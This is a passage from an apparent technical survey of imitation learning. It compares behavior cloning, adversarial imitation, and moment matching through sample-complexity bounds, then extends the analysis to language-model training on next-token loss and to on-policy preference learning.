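Other evidence is mixed. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) found that ValueDICE's success on HalfCheetah depended on which algorithm had produced the demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues cite experiments in which ValueDICE did worse than cloning on several tasks, and suggest that the exponential in its objective is hard to estimate from samples. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) removed this problem and reported matching the expert from one trajectory without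 interacting with the environment. Since cloning with weight decay nearly does the same, the result doesn't show that offline matching is better than cloning.

### Is it the interaction?

Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, attribute the success of adversarial methods with few demonstrations simply to the extra information these methods use. Cloning learns only from the recordings, while GAIL also learns from how the environment responds to millions of its own actions. GAIL therefore uses more total data even when both methods are given the same number of demonstrations, and the adversarial loss may explain little of its advantage.

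The moment-matching reply is that interaction is the purpose of the method, because matching reward moments requires rollouts, whereas a simulator would not change cloning's loss. But the dispute over ValueDICE supports Park and Yang, since the advantage over well-regularized cloning largely disappeared without rollouts. Whether GAIL is preferable therefore depends on whether 25 million steps of interaction are easier to obtain than a few more demonstrations.

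Park and Yang propose getting the extra information from recordings of mediocre policies, which are often plentiful. They train a model of the environment on these recordings and run adversarial imitation inside the model. In their bound, the error from having few expert samples grows linearly with the effective horizon, but the error from the model grows quadratically. In simulated control tasks with few expert demonstrations, the method always outperformed cloning.

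### Adversarial imitation on a large robot policy

*TAD* (Trajectory-only Adversarial Distillation; Zhu and Wang, 2026) applied adversarial imitation to a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The arm has to put an object on a plate. The expert, or teacher, is a model of the same design trained further by reinforcement learning. The method uses 1,280 teacher trajectories, from which the discriminator receives only the arm's joint positions. The student practices in the simulator with the log-odds reward and no task reward.

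Zhu and Wang compared TAD with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's actions in the states that the student reaches.

| Policy | Success at some point | Success at the end | Student rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 26.2% | 20.3% | – |
| TAD | 76.6% | 58.6% | 76,800 |
| On-policy distillation | 81.6% | 59.4% | 15,360 |
| Teacher | 93.8% | 77.3% | – |

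TAD performed nearly as well as on-policy distillation without access to the teacher's scores, but it used five times as many rollouts. Its discriminator receives no information about the object, which limits what the student can learn from it. In one episode, an earlier version of the student put the object on the plate and then took it off.

Getting the method to work took several attempts. In an early version, the discriminator separated teacher from student with 99.8% accuracy, but the student's success rate stayed at 25.4%. Later, with a different discriminator setup, the success rate was 26.2% at a low policy learning rate and 68.8% at a rate 25 times higher, though the training lengths also differed. An accurate discriminator is therefore not enough if the policy can't use its reward.

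The experiment covers one task and one kind of model. Zhu and Wang also did not clone the 1,280 teacher trajectories directly, so it remains unknown whether TAD does better than supervised learning on the same data. They cite Takebayashi and colleagues (2026), who extend adversarial imitation to a learner whose body differs from the demonstrator's and test simulation-trained policies on a real robot.

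## How many demonstrations cloning and matching need

Whether a simulator helps more than a few extra demonstrations depends on how much each demonstration reduces the error. The bounds for moment matching and GAIL are mostly stated in terms of a given error ε. Other theoretical work fixes the number of demonstrations n and bounds the gap that remains when the learner uses them well. Most of this work assumes a realizable expert, meaning that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, so enough data can remove the error entirely.

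### A table of states

Rajaraman and colleagues study the tabular case, in which there are |S| states and the learner stores a separate action for every state at every step. If the expert is deterministic, cloning copies the recorded action for each state that appears in the recordings at a given step, and chooses arbitrarily for the others. It can therefore err only in states that are missing from the recordings at that step.

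If the expert is in a state at step t with probability p, all n recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the state contributes at most p(1 − p)^n to the expected error rate. This product never exceeds 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718, because the recordings almost always include common states, and rare states are seldom visited. Summing over the states gives an expected error rate of at most |S|/(en), so the gap is at most |S|T²/(en) by the classic quadratic bound. With 10 states, 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, the gap is at most 3.7.

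No other offline learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. One hard task has one common state and several rare ones, each of which comes up at a given step with probability 1/n. The expert's action leads to a new random state, and any other action leads to a trap with no reward. Each rare state has about a 37% chance of being missing from the demonstrations at that step. A learner that reaches a missing state has to guess the expert's action, and if it guesses wrong, it loses the reward from every remaining step.

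Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the lower bound, of order |S|T²/n, also holds for a learner that acts in the environment for n episodes and can ask the expert about every state it visits. Such a learner comes across the rare states no more often than the expert did. Without further assumptions, then, DAgger has no better worst case than cloning. (The trap makes recovery impossible, so this doesn't contradict DAgger's better bound for recoverable tasks.)

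Knowing the transition rule does help. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case, Mimic-MD, splits the recordings into two halves.

1. It copies the expert's action wherever the first half contains one.
2. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert is in each state taking each action after passing through at least one state missing from the first half.
3. It uses the transition rule to compute the same frequencies for the learner, and chooses the remaining actions to bring them as close as possible to the estimates.

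The gap is of order |S|T^(3/2)/n for a deterministic expert. The saving comes from step 2, because only a fraction of order |S|T/n of the expert's trajectories pass through a missing state. Estimating a probability p from n samples gives an error of about √(p/n), which is small when p is small. When this fraction is spread over |S| states, the errors add up to about |S|√T/n per step, or |S|T^(3/2)/n over the episode. Rajaraman and colleagues did not find a similar saving for stochastic experts.

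### Noise in the expert's averages

Ordinary moment matching compares the learner with the recorded averages in every state, including those where the expert's action is already known. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* proves that moment matching's gap is at most of order T√(|S|/n), and that it can be as large as T/√n even with two states. The earlier example of rooms A and B, where the learner took a bad action to match an uneven sample, is based on this result.

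Matching's worst-case gap grows more slowly with T than cloning's, but it also shrinks more slowly as n increases. One recording that visits a state is enough to learn a deterministic expert's action there, whereas the error in an estimated frequency falls only as one over the square root of the number of recordings. The table gives the order of each gap for |S| = 10 and T = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms and capping each gap at T.

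| Demonstrations n | Cloning, \|S\|T²/n | Moment matching, T√(\|S\|/n) | Mimic-MD or replay estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Cloning overtakes moment matching at n = |S|T², here 100,000 recordings. With less data, matching does better because it also learns something about unrecorded states. In another example from the same paper, the expert's action always leads to a random state in a top row, and a small dataset misses some of these states. Cloning has no information about what to do in the missed states, while matching takes the expert's action because that action leads back to states the expert visits.

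Replay estimation combines the two strengths, and extends Mimic-MD beyond small tables of states. The learner first clones the expert from half of the recordings and runs the cloned policy many times in a simulator. It also needs a score M(s, t) between 0 and 1 for how far to trust the cloned action in state s at step t. The product of the scores along a trajectory up to step t,

w_t = M(s_1, 1) · M(s_2, 2) · … · M(s_t, t),

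is high only if the cloned policy was reliable at every step so far. The estimate of the expert's moment is then

average over simulated rollouts of Σ_t w_t · f(s_t, a_t) + average over the other recordings of Σ_t (1 − w_t) · f(s_t, a_t).

Plentiful simulated data thus covers the situations where cloning is reliable, and recordings cover the rest. The learner then matches these improved averages as usual. In practice, M can be computed from the disagreement among several policies cloned from different random initializations. In one simulated control task, replay estimation nearly matched the expert, while plain moment matching made hardly any progress.

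### Log loss over whole trajectories

The tabular bounds treat each step as a separate learning problem. Foster and colleagues instead analyze cloning with the log loss for any finite policy class Π, and they measure the error on whole trajectories. Since minimizing the summed log loss is maximum likelihood over trajectories, the natural measure is the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions,

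D²(P, Q) = Σ_o (√P(o) − √Q(o))²,

where o runs over all possible trajectories. It is 0 if the two distributions are equal and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy π satisfies

D²(P_π, P_E) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where P_π and P_E are the trajectory distributions of learner and expert. For a finite class, the proof is short.

1. Take any policy in Π, and let L be the probability it gives to the n recordings divided by the probability the expert gives to them.
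2. For one recording, the expected square root of this ratio is Σ_o √(P_π(o) · P_E(o)) = 1 − D²/2. The recordings are independent, so the expected value of √L is (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2).
3. By Markov's inequality, the policy fits the recordings at least as well as the expert does with probability at most e^(−nD²/2).
4. If D² is greater than 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, this probability is less than δ/|Π|. The chance that any policy this far from the expert fits as well as the expert is therefore less than δ.
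5. Cloning picks the policy that fits best. Because the expert is in Π, this policy fits at least as well as the expert, so with probability at least 1 − δ it lies within the bound.

The horizon does not appear in the proof because each trajectory counts as one sample, whatever its length. If log(|Π|/δ) = 50 and n = 10,000, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 2 × 50/10,000 = 0.01, whether an episode lasts a hundred steps or a million. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), log(|Π|/δ) = 50 corresponds to about 2.6 × 10^20 candidate policies.

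To get from distance to reward, suppose the expert is deterministic and the total reward lies between 0 and R. Let ρ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's actions at any point in an episode. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, because until the first disagreement they do the same thing. The learner can lose reward only in episodes with a departure, so the gap is at most Rρ. The expert never produces a trajectory with a departure, so such trajectories alone contribute ρ to D². Foster and colleagues use a looser constant and obtain

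J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 4R · D²(P_π, P_E) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

In the example, the gap is at most 4% of R. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, the learner loses at most 0.04 at any horizon. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the bound on the loss grows linearly with the horizon, from 4 over 100 steps to 40 over 1,000.

This is consistent with the bound εT². If the chance of any departure is at most 4%, a cliff walker with a constant error rate has a per-step error rate of at most about 0.0004 over 100 steps and 0.00004 over 1,000. Longer recordings contain more examples of the expert's choices, so the same number of recordings gives a smaller ε, which cancels one of the two factors of T.

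### One policy for all steps, or one for each

This linear bound is consistent with the tabular lower bound of |S|T²/n because log|Π| can itself grow with T. If the policy is the same at every step, a table with |S| states and |A| actions allows |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so log|Π| = |S| log|A|. If the policy can be different at every step, as Rajaraman and colleagues assume, the learner can't use what it finds out about a state at step 3 to choose an action in the same state at step 4. log|Π| is then T times as large, which makes the bound quadratic in T.

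The table gives Foster and colleagues' bound for 10 states, two actions, 100,000 recordings and rewards of up to 1 per step, at 95% confidence.

| Horizon T | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.085 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 555 |

In practice, learners nearly always share parameters across steps. A language model, for example, uses the same weights for every token.

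Without sharing, DAgger can still help. Foster and colleagues prove that a log-loss version of it has a gap of order

κ · Σ_t log(|Π_t| · T/δ) / n,

where κ is the recoverability and Π_t is the set of possible policies for step t. For separate policies, the sum of the log|Π_t| is log|Π|, so DAgger replaces R in cloning's bound by κ, which can be much smaller. With sharing, every log|Π_t| can be as large as log|Π|, and the bound becomes κT log|Π|/n, usually no better than cloning's. Foster and colleagues also construct a task with two states, two candidate policies and κ = 1 on which any learner, with or without access to the expert, has a gap of order T/n. No interactive method can therefore improve on cloning's linear bound for every realizable class.

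### Experts that randomize

With a stochastic expert, the gap shrinks more slowly as the data grows. Foster and colleagues define

σ² = Σ_t E_E[(Q^E(s_t, π_E(s_t)) − Q^E(s_t, a_t))²],

where Q^E(s, π_E(s)) is the average action value over the expert's own choices. This measures how much the expert's random choices affect its total reward. Up to constants and a logarithm, cloning's gap is then at most

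√(σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and only the second term remains. For other experts, σ² can be as large as R². When it is that large and each step gives up to 1 unit of reward, the gap is of order T√(log|Π|/n). The gap grows linearly in T for a fixed number of recordings, but the number of recordings needed for a fixed gap grows like T², compared with T for a deterministic expert. Foster and colleagues prove that this quadratic dependence is unavoidable in the worst case, even for learners that can query the expert.

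The driver who picks one of two lanes by a coin toss shows when this happens. If the right lane earns 1 per step and the driver keeps the same lane for all 100 steps, the one toss raises or lowers the expected total by 50, so σ² = 2,500. If the driver tosses again at every step, each toss raises or lowers it by only 0.5, so σ² = 25. With D² = 0.01, the leading term of Foster and colleagues' bound, √(6σ²D²), is 12.2 for the single toss and 1.2 for repeated tosses. Doubling the horizon doubles the first but multiplies the second only by √2. In general, σ² is at most κ²T, so a small κ avoids the quadratic data requirement. Here κ must cover actions better than the expert's as well as worse ones, whereas DAgger's bound depends only on the worse ones. Foster and colleagues leave open whether that weaker condition would be enough here.

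Rajaraman and colleagues' tabular bound for stochastic experts shrinks faster than this, like log(n)/n, but it applies to the gap averaged over possible datasets, where positive and negative gaps can cancel. The learner gets less reward than the driver if the recordings overrepresent the left lane, and more if they overrepresent the right. For any particular dataset, the gap is typically of order 1/√n.

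Moment matching is sensitive to another kind of randomness, the variance σ_E² of the expert's total reward. This variance includes luck in the environment, so it can be large even if the expert is deterministic. Li and colleagues analyze adversarial imitation with a learned model, scaling the total reward to at most 1. In their analysis, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of σ_E² · log|R|/ε² recordings, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. Cloning a deterministic expert takes on the order of log|Π|/ε. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.01 and σ_E = 0.5, matching needs 2,500 log|R| recordings and cloning needs 100 log|Π|, so matching needs fewer only if log|Π| is more than 25 times log|R|.

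### Tests at different horizons

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by cloning neural-network experts with networks of the same architecture. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed at 1, so the theory predicts no growth with the horizon unless the task becomes harder to represent.

Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right, and in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game with nine possible actions. As the horizon grew, the gap hardly changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more state–action pairs.

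For text, a small transformer had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. It earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Here the gap did increase with the number of symbols to generate. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, which makes log|Π| larger. In support, they found that the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, also increased with length. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a larger policy class can explain almost any growth with the horizon. It also limits what "independent of the horizon" means for language, where longer outputs are often harder to produce.

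### Actions that are real numbers

Like the classic quadratic bound, the Hellinger argument counts only exact matches with the expert's actions, which are unrealistic for motor commands. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. A learner with n exact samples of a function on [0, 1] whose slope is at most 1 can predict the function to within an error of order 1/n, but in the worst case its prediction is still wrong with probability 1 if only an exact match counts. For a deterministic expert with continuous actions, the Hellinger distance can therefore stay at its maximum even as the predictions become very accurate. The recorded Walker2d expert was of this kind, so the flat curve there is stronger evidence about that task than about the theorem.

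Simchowitz and colleagues also construct tasks that look harmless: the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially fast, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. A learner can make its supervised error ε_n shrink steadily with n. But any method that learns only from recordings and outputs a smooth policy of the current state, with at most a fixed amount of added noise, has an execution error of at least a constant times

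min(1.05^T · ε_n, c),

on some task in the family, where c depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two possible worlds, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which one it is in. Each world has its own expert, whose corrections stabilize that world but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. If the learner imitates well, its corrections amplify its small errors in one of the worlds.

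The result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning and moment matching if they learn only from recordings. It doesn't apply to learners that practice in the environment, because practice can reveal which world they are in. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify remedies for offline learners. Cloning works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough to show how it corrects deviations. The proof also doesn't cover policies that commit to several actions at a time or whose randomness depends on the state. In a simulation of one such task, ordinary cloning compounded its errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. If the dynamics are unstable, no offline method avoids exponential error growth in the worst case.

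Rounding actions to a finite list would restore exact matches, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that research on continuous control therefore relies on stability conditions and measures the distance between trajectories in space. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains intuitively that some dependence on the horizon may remain because fitting the expert's recorded actions guarantees a good policy only near the recorded trajectories.

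### Very few demonstrations

With only a handful of recordings, most of these bounds exceed T and are therefore empty. Yet this is where adversarial imitation did best in practice, sometimes from a single trajectory of 1,000 steps. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, explain this for tasks resembling the cliff, where a wrong action can lead to a bad state with no way out. They prove that matching occupancies in total variation has a gap of order

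min(1, √(|S|/n))

on these tasks, at any horizon. With 100 states and 10 recordings, the gap is at most a constant, while the general bound T√(|S|/n) is larger than T.

This is because the learner can use later steps to work out what to do earlier. In a state missing from the demonstrations, a wrong action leads over the edge, where the expert never is, and this worsens the match with the expert at every later step. The learner can therefore identify the right action without having seen the expert take it there. It can't do this at the last step, but a mistake there reduces the total reward by at most 1.

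This depends on the structure of the task. Xu and colleagues also study tasks in which no action changes the state, so later occupancies contain no information about earlier actions. In these tasks, the gap can be of order T√(|S|/n), which is linear in the horizon T.

### What interaction can still add

Foster and colleagues stress that their lower bound only rules out an advantage for interaction that holds for every realizable policy class. Interaction can still help on particular tasks. In one two-step example, the expert's first choice follows a complicated random rule, but a simple second action can correct any first one. An offline learner needs many recordings to learn the rule, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction in a few episodes. In another example, a learner that explores can identify the expert's policy almost at once from a state the expert never visits. Foster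 and colleagues acknowledge that both tasks are artificial, and neither benefit has much to do with the horizon.

The comparison also depends on how data is counted. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labeled states instead of trajectories. Its method, Stagger, runs the current policy and asks the expert to label one random state from the rollout. For a deterministic expert, Stagger's gap after N labels is of order κT log|Π|/N. Cloning from N recorded state–action pairs has only N/T trajectories, so its bound is RT log|Π|/N. If an expert's answer costs C times as much as a recorded pair, Stagger has the better bound when C is well below R/κ. For a 1,000-step task with rewards of up to 1 per step and κ = 10, that means well below 100. In simulated control tasks, Stagger often matched cloning's performance with half as many labels, though its advantage was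 smaller on the easier ones.

Recordings can also contain errors that the learner shouldn't copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert that takes an action from a noise distribution with probability η at each step. The learner has to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. With recordings alone, the number needed in the worst case grows like (1 − η)^(−T−2), even if the learner knows the noise distribution. For η = 0.05, this factor is about 190 at 100 steps and 32,000 at 200. The recordings rarely contain long stretches without an error, so they provide little evidence about what the expert would do late in an episode without the noise. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with T.

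Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7 in explicit steps. When the expert made no errors, cloning learned fastest. When the expert had a 0.2 probability of error at each token and produced only random tokens after its first error, cloning learned nothing even after more than a million expert interactions. Their on-policy method, in which the student always writes its most probable token and the noisy expert supplies feedback on the result, reached perfect accuracy.

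## Text generation as a decision process

A robot has to find out where its actions lead, but a language model does not. To treat text as a Markov decision process, let the state s_j be the prompt together with the first j − 1 tokens, and let the action be the next token, x_j. The transition rule appends the token to the text:

s_{j+1} = (s_j, x_j).

The language model is the policy π(x_j | s_j), and its rollouts are the texts it generates. The horizon T is the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, and shorter texts can be padded with an end marker.

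The transition rule is deterministic and known in advance, so a rollout contains no information about the environment. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, given a reward function, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling any text. In practice this is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Sampling makes the computation feasible without adding data.

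Text generation also differs from most control tasks because the state includes every earlier token. A car that drifts out of its lane can steer back to a state the expert also visits, but a wrong token stays in the text. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that the usual argument for interaction, that it teaches the learner to recover from mistakes, applies to language models unless they can backtrack.

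A model can still write "no, that's wrong" and continue correctly. Whether this counts as recovery depends on the reward. A judge who checks only the final answer will ignore the error and its correction, but a discriminator that compares whole texts can penalize them if the expert's texts contain no such corrections.

### Next-token training already matches whole texts

The probability of a text x is the product of its token probabilities, P_π(x) = Π_j π(x_j | s_j). The logarithm of the ratio P_E(x)/P_π(x), where P_E is the expert's distribution over texts, is therefore a sum over tokens. Averaging it over the expert's texts gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

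KL(P_E ‖ P_π) = Σ_j ℓ_j, where ℓ_j = E_{s_j∼E}[KL(π_E(· | s_j) ‖ π(· | s_j))].

Here ℓ_j is the average extra log loss at token j, measured on prefixes the expert wrote. Cloning minimizes the sum of these terms plus the expert's unpredictability, which no policy can change. So with unlimited data, next-token training minimizes a divergence between distributions over whole texts, even though its loss is computed one token at a time.

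Under this identity, the KL divergence can still be large for a long sequence even if ℓ_j is small at every token. If ℓ_j is 0.001 at every token, the divergence is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 1 for 1,000. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most about 0.22 and 0.71, respectively.

### Matching prefixes reweights the same losses

The KL divergence used to match state–action occupancy includes a term for the mismatch in states, which cloning leaves out, as Wulfmeier and colleagues note, but on text this term consists of the same token losses.

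A state and action at step t together form a prefix of t tokens. The occupancy averages the distributions over prefixes of length 1 to T, and prefixes of different lengths never coincide. The divergence between occupancies is therefore the average of the divergences at each length. Applying the chain rule to each gives

KL(d_E ‖ d_π) = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_{j≤t} ℓ_j = Σ_j [(T − j + 1)/T] · ℓ_j.

The loss at token j appears once for each of the T − j + 1 prefixes that contain the token. For four tokens, the weights from first to last are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

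| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes containing the token | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight in occupancy matching | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Weight in cloning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, the same argument gives token j the weight γ^{j−1}. In either case, the learner can compute the objective from the expert's texts alone, without rollouts or a discriminator.

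This doesn't work for a car, because many histories lead to the same state. The distribution of positions on the road depends on how the environment merges those histories, so the learner has to know or sample the transitions to compute it.

The weights make no difference if the learner can choose its prediction for every prefix separately, because it can then minimize each term independently. They matter when reducing the loss at one token increases it at another. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.3 at the first of four tokens and none afterwards, while another has a loss of 0.5 at the last token only. The first model has the lower loss under cloning, 0.3 against 0.5. Under occupancy matching, the second has the lower loss, 0.125 against 0.3, because an error at the last token affects only one of the four prefixes and so has a weight of 1/4.

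To do more than a reweighting, a method has to use another divergence, such as the reverse KL divergence; compare only some features of the texts, as a limited discriminator does; or choose a better model than cloning does when the model class doesn't contain the expert.

### When no available model is right

Foster and colleagues proved that if the model class contains the expert, behavior cloning's error on whole texts need not grow with their length. Real language models probably never meet this condition. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a model with limited capacity trained on all the text on the internet, and a weak student trained on the output of a powerful teacher.

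They ask how much worse the trained model π̂ can be than the best model in its class Π. The measure is again the squared Hellinger distance D² between distributions over whole texts:

D²(P_π̂, P_E) ≤ C · min_{π∈Π} D²(P_π, P_E) + (an error that shrinks as n grows).

The approximation factor C should ideally be a small constant. If it grows with T, longer texts get worse even when the class contains a good model and the data is unlimited. The distance D also limits the loss of reward. If the total reward for a text is between 0 and 1, the imitation gap is at most D.

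Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C grows in proportion to T for next-token training with the log loss. Their example has a common, an occasional and a rare type of prompt. The expert answers rare prompts with T copies of the letter b, and all others with T copies of a. The class contains two models:

- Model A is perfect except on rare prompts, where it gives b a probability of only 0.1 at every token.
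- Model B is perfect except on occasional prompts, where it gets the first letter wrong a fifth of the time.

Suppose 0.1% of the prompts are rare and occasional prompts are 2.3T times as common, where 2.3 is the log loss at probability 0.1.

| Length T | Occasional prompts | Log loss, A | Log loss, B | Wrong texts, A | Wrong texts, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.5% | 0.115 | 0.026 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
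| 100 | 23.0% | 0.230 | 0.051 | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| 200 | 46.1% | 0.461 | 0.103 | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Cloning selects model B in every case, although B produces up to 92 times as many wrong texts as A. On a rare prompt, A has already failed after its first token, and the reward can't fall any further. But the log loss increases by another 2.3 for each remaining token, so the penalty for a single bad text grows with its length.

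The factor is at most of order T log W if no token is more than W times as likely under the expert as under any model in the class. Without such a limit, the factor can be infinite, because a single recorded token rules out any model that gives it probability zero, however good the model is otherwise.

A rare text that happens to appear in a small dataset can dominate the loss, so a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ has a further factor of 1/δ. Rohatgi and colleagues remove this factor by training models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with a more robust test on the remaining data. If the expert is a teacher model whose token probabilities are available, mixing a small share of them into the student's probabilities inside the logarithm also removes the need for the limit W. The factor T remains with both methods.

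They then prove that some tasks force a factor of order T on any method that sets separate parameters for each position in the text, in order, using the expert's predictions up to that position and its own earlier choices. This holds even if the method knows the expert's distribution exactly. The theorem covers every loss that is a sum over tokens, and some interactive imitation methods.

This theorem gives less reason for concern in practice than the example with the two models. In its construction, the best model's squared distance from the expert is 2^(−T), or about 10^(−30) for 100 tokens, so a squared distance a hundred times larger would still do no harm. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

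### A min-max estimator

The information needed to avoid the factor T is present in the recordings. Rohatgi and colleagues extract it with the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics that compares each model π with every rival π′ in the class:

π̂ = argmin_π max_{π′} Σ_i τ(P_π(x^i) / P_π′(x^i)), where τ(z) = (√(1/z) − 1) / (√(1/z) + 1).

The sum runs over the recorded texts x^i. The function τ is near −1 when π makes a text far more likely than its rival does, near 1 when π makes it far less likely, and 0 when both give it the same probability. If we replaced τ with the negative logarithm, the choice of rival would no longer matter and the method would reduce to cloning. But because τ is bounded, no text can contribute more than 1 to the sum, whatever its length.

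In the example with 100 tokens, comparing A with B gives a value of almost 1 on each rare text and −0.056 on each occasional one. The average is 0.001 × 1 − 0.230 × 0.056 ≈ −0.012, so the ρ-estimator picks A, whereas cloning picked B. In general, the estimator's factor C is a constant that doesn't depend on T, and the estimator keeps cloning's full guarantee when the class contains the expert.

Training is computationally difficult because it has to solve a min-max problem in which the ratio is a product over all T tokens. If two models differ by an average of 0.1 in log probability per token, their ratio after 1,000 tokens is e^100 or e^(−100). At these values τ is almost flat, so a gradient method gets almost no signal. Replacing the rival model's probabilities with a teacher's turns the problem into a single minimization, but Rohatgi and colleagues don't expect that version to be efficient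 in general either.

They also give evidence that the difficulty is not specific to this estimator. They consider models that compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features, like the last layer of a transformer with everything below it frozen. Cloning is efficient for such models. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring C down to a constant, or even to certain functions that grow more slowly than any power of T. (The assumption is that it is hard to find a hidden set of bits from noisy reports of whether their sum is odd or even.)

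The result doesn't rule out partial improvements, such as a factor of √T. For two-letter alphabets, Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the factor to T/K by learning blocks of K tokens jointly. This takes polynomial time for any fixed K, but the time grows steeply with K. The hardness result also doesn't apply to a student with access to its teacher's token probabilities.

### What this means for adversarial methods

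Like GAIL, the ρ-estimator solves a min-max problem and evaluates more than one token at a time. It supports the general idea that comparing whole texts can correct a weakness of next-token training, but it is not evidence that GAIL does so. The ρ-estimator compares each model with another from the same class, using only expert texts. GAIL's discriminator also needs the learner's own texts, and its limits determine which errors it can detect.

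The hardness result even counts against adversarial imitation as a general solution, because the theorem covers any efficient adversarial method that learns from texts alone. The theorem still applies when the method uses rollouts, since the learner can generate them from what it already has.

The theorem measures errors against every possible reward, which Rohatgi and colleagues note may be too pessimistic if the true reward has a known structure. Moment matching assumes such a structure, namely that the true reward depends only on a few features. If that assumption holds, a discriminator can avoid the worst case by comparing those features, without solving the general problem.

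### Why on-policy training can still help

Training on rollouts often works better, which is puzzling if rollouts add no information. Swamy and colleagues investigate this for learning from preferences, where people compare two texts for the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the recorded comparisons. A second approach fits a reward model to the same comparisons, then trains the policy on its own texts, scored by that model. This second approach cannot add information about people's preferences and may lose some, yet it usually gives better results.

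In an idealized case, the two approaches are equivalent. Both assume that people prefer text x to text y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With an entropy bonus, the best policy for a reward r generates x with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}. If the reward model has the form r(x) = log P_π(x) for some policy π in the policy class, then the best policy for this reward is π itself. Fitting the reward first and the policy second therefore gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

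Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for imitation from demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) raises the probability of expert texts and lowers that of the learner's own. In a linear version of the method, the average contribution of the learner's texts to the update is

Σ_x P_π(x) · ∇ log P_π(x) = ∇ Σ_x P_π(x) = ∇1 = 0.

The expected update is therefore the same as cloning's. Contrasting expert texts with rollouts adds nothing on average if every rollout receives the same weight. A critic helps only if it distinguishes better rollouts from worse ones.

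Swamy and colleagues nevertheless found a gap between on-policy and offline training when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same data, starting model and optimizer for both. In on-policy training, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the on-policy model to those from the offline model. On-policy training even improved a policy that had already trained on all the comparisons, without any new human judgments.

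The evidence counted against several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that extra samples do not help by making optimization easier. The advantage also remained when all of the reward model's training texts came from one policy, so it did not depend on training with a wide variety of texts. Reward models that score a whole text ranked new texts better than reward models built from token probabilities, but they also did better on familiar kinds of text, which itself needs explaining.

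Swamy and colleagues favor a generation–verification gap as the explanation. The rule for recognizing a good summary may be simpler than the rule for writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from fewer comparisons, and optimizing the policy against it then limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This is the classic argument for inverse reinforcement learning, and it explains how learning a reward first can help without adding data. The argument holds even when the policy and the reward model are networks of the same size, provided that training tends to find simple functions first.

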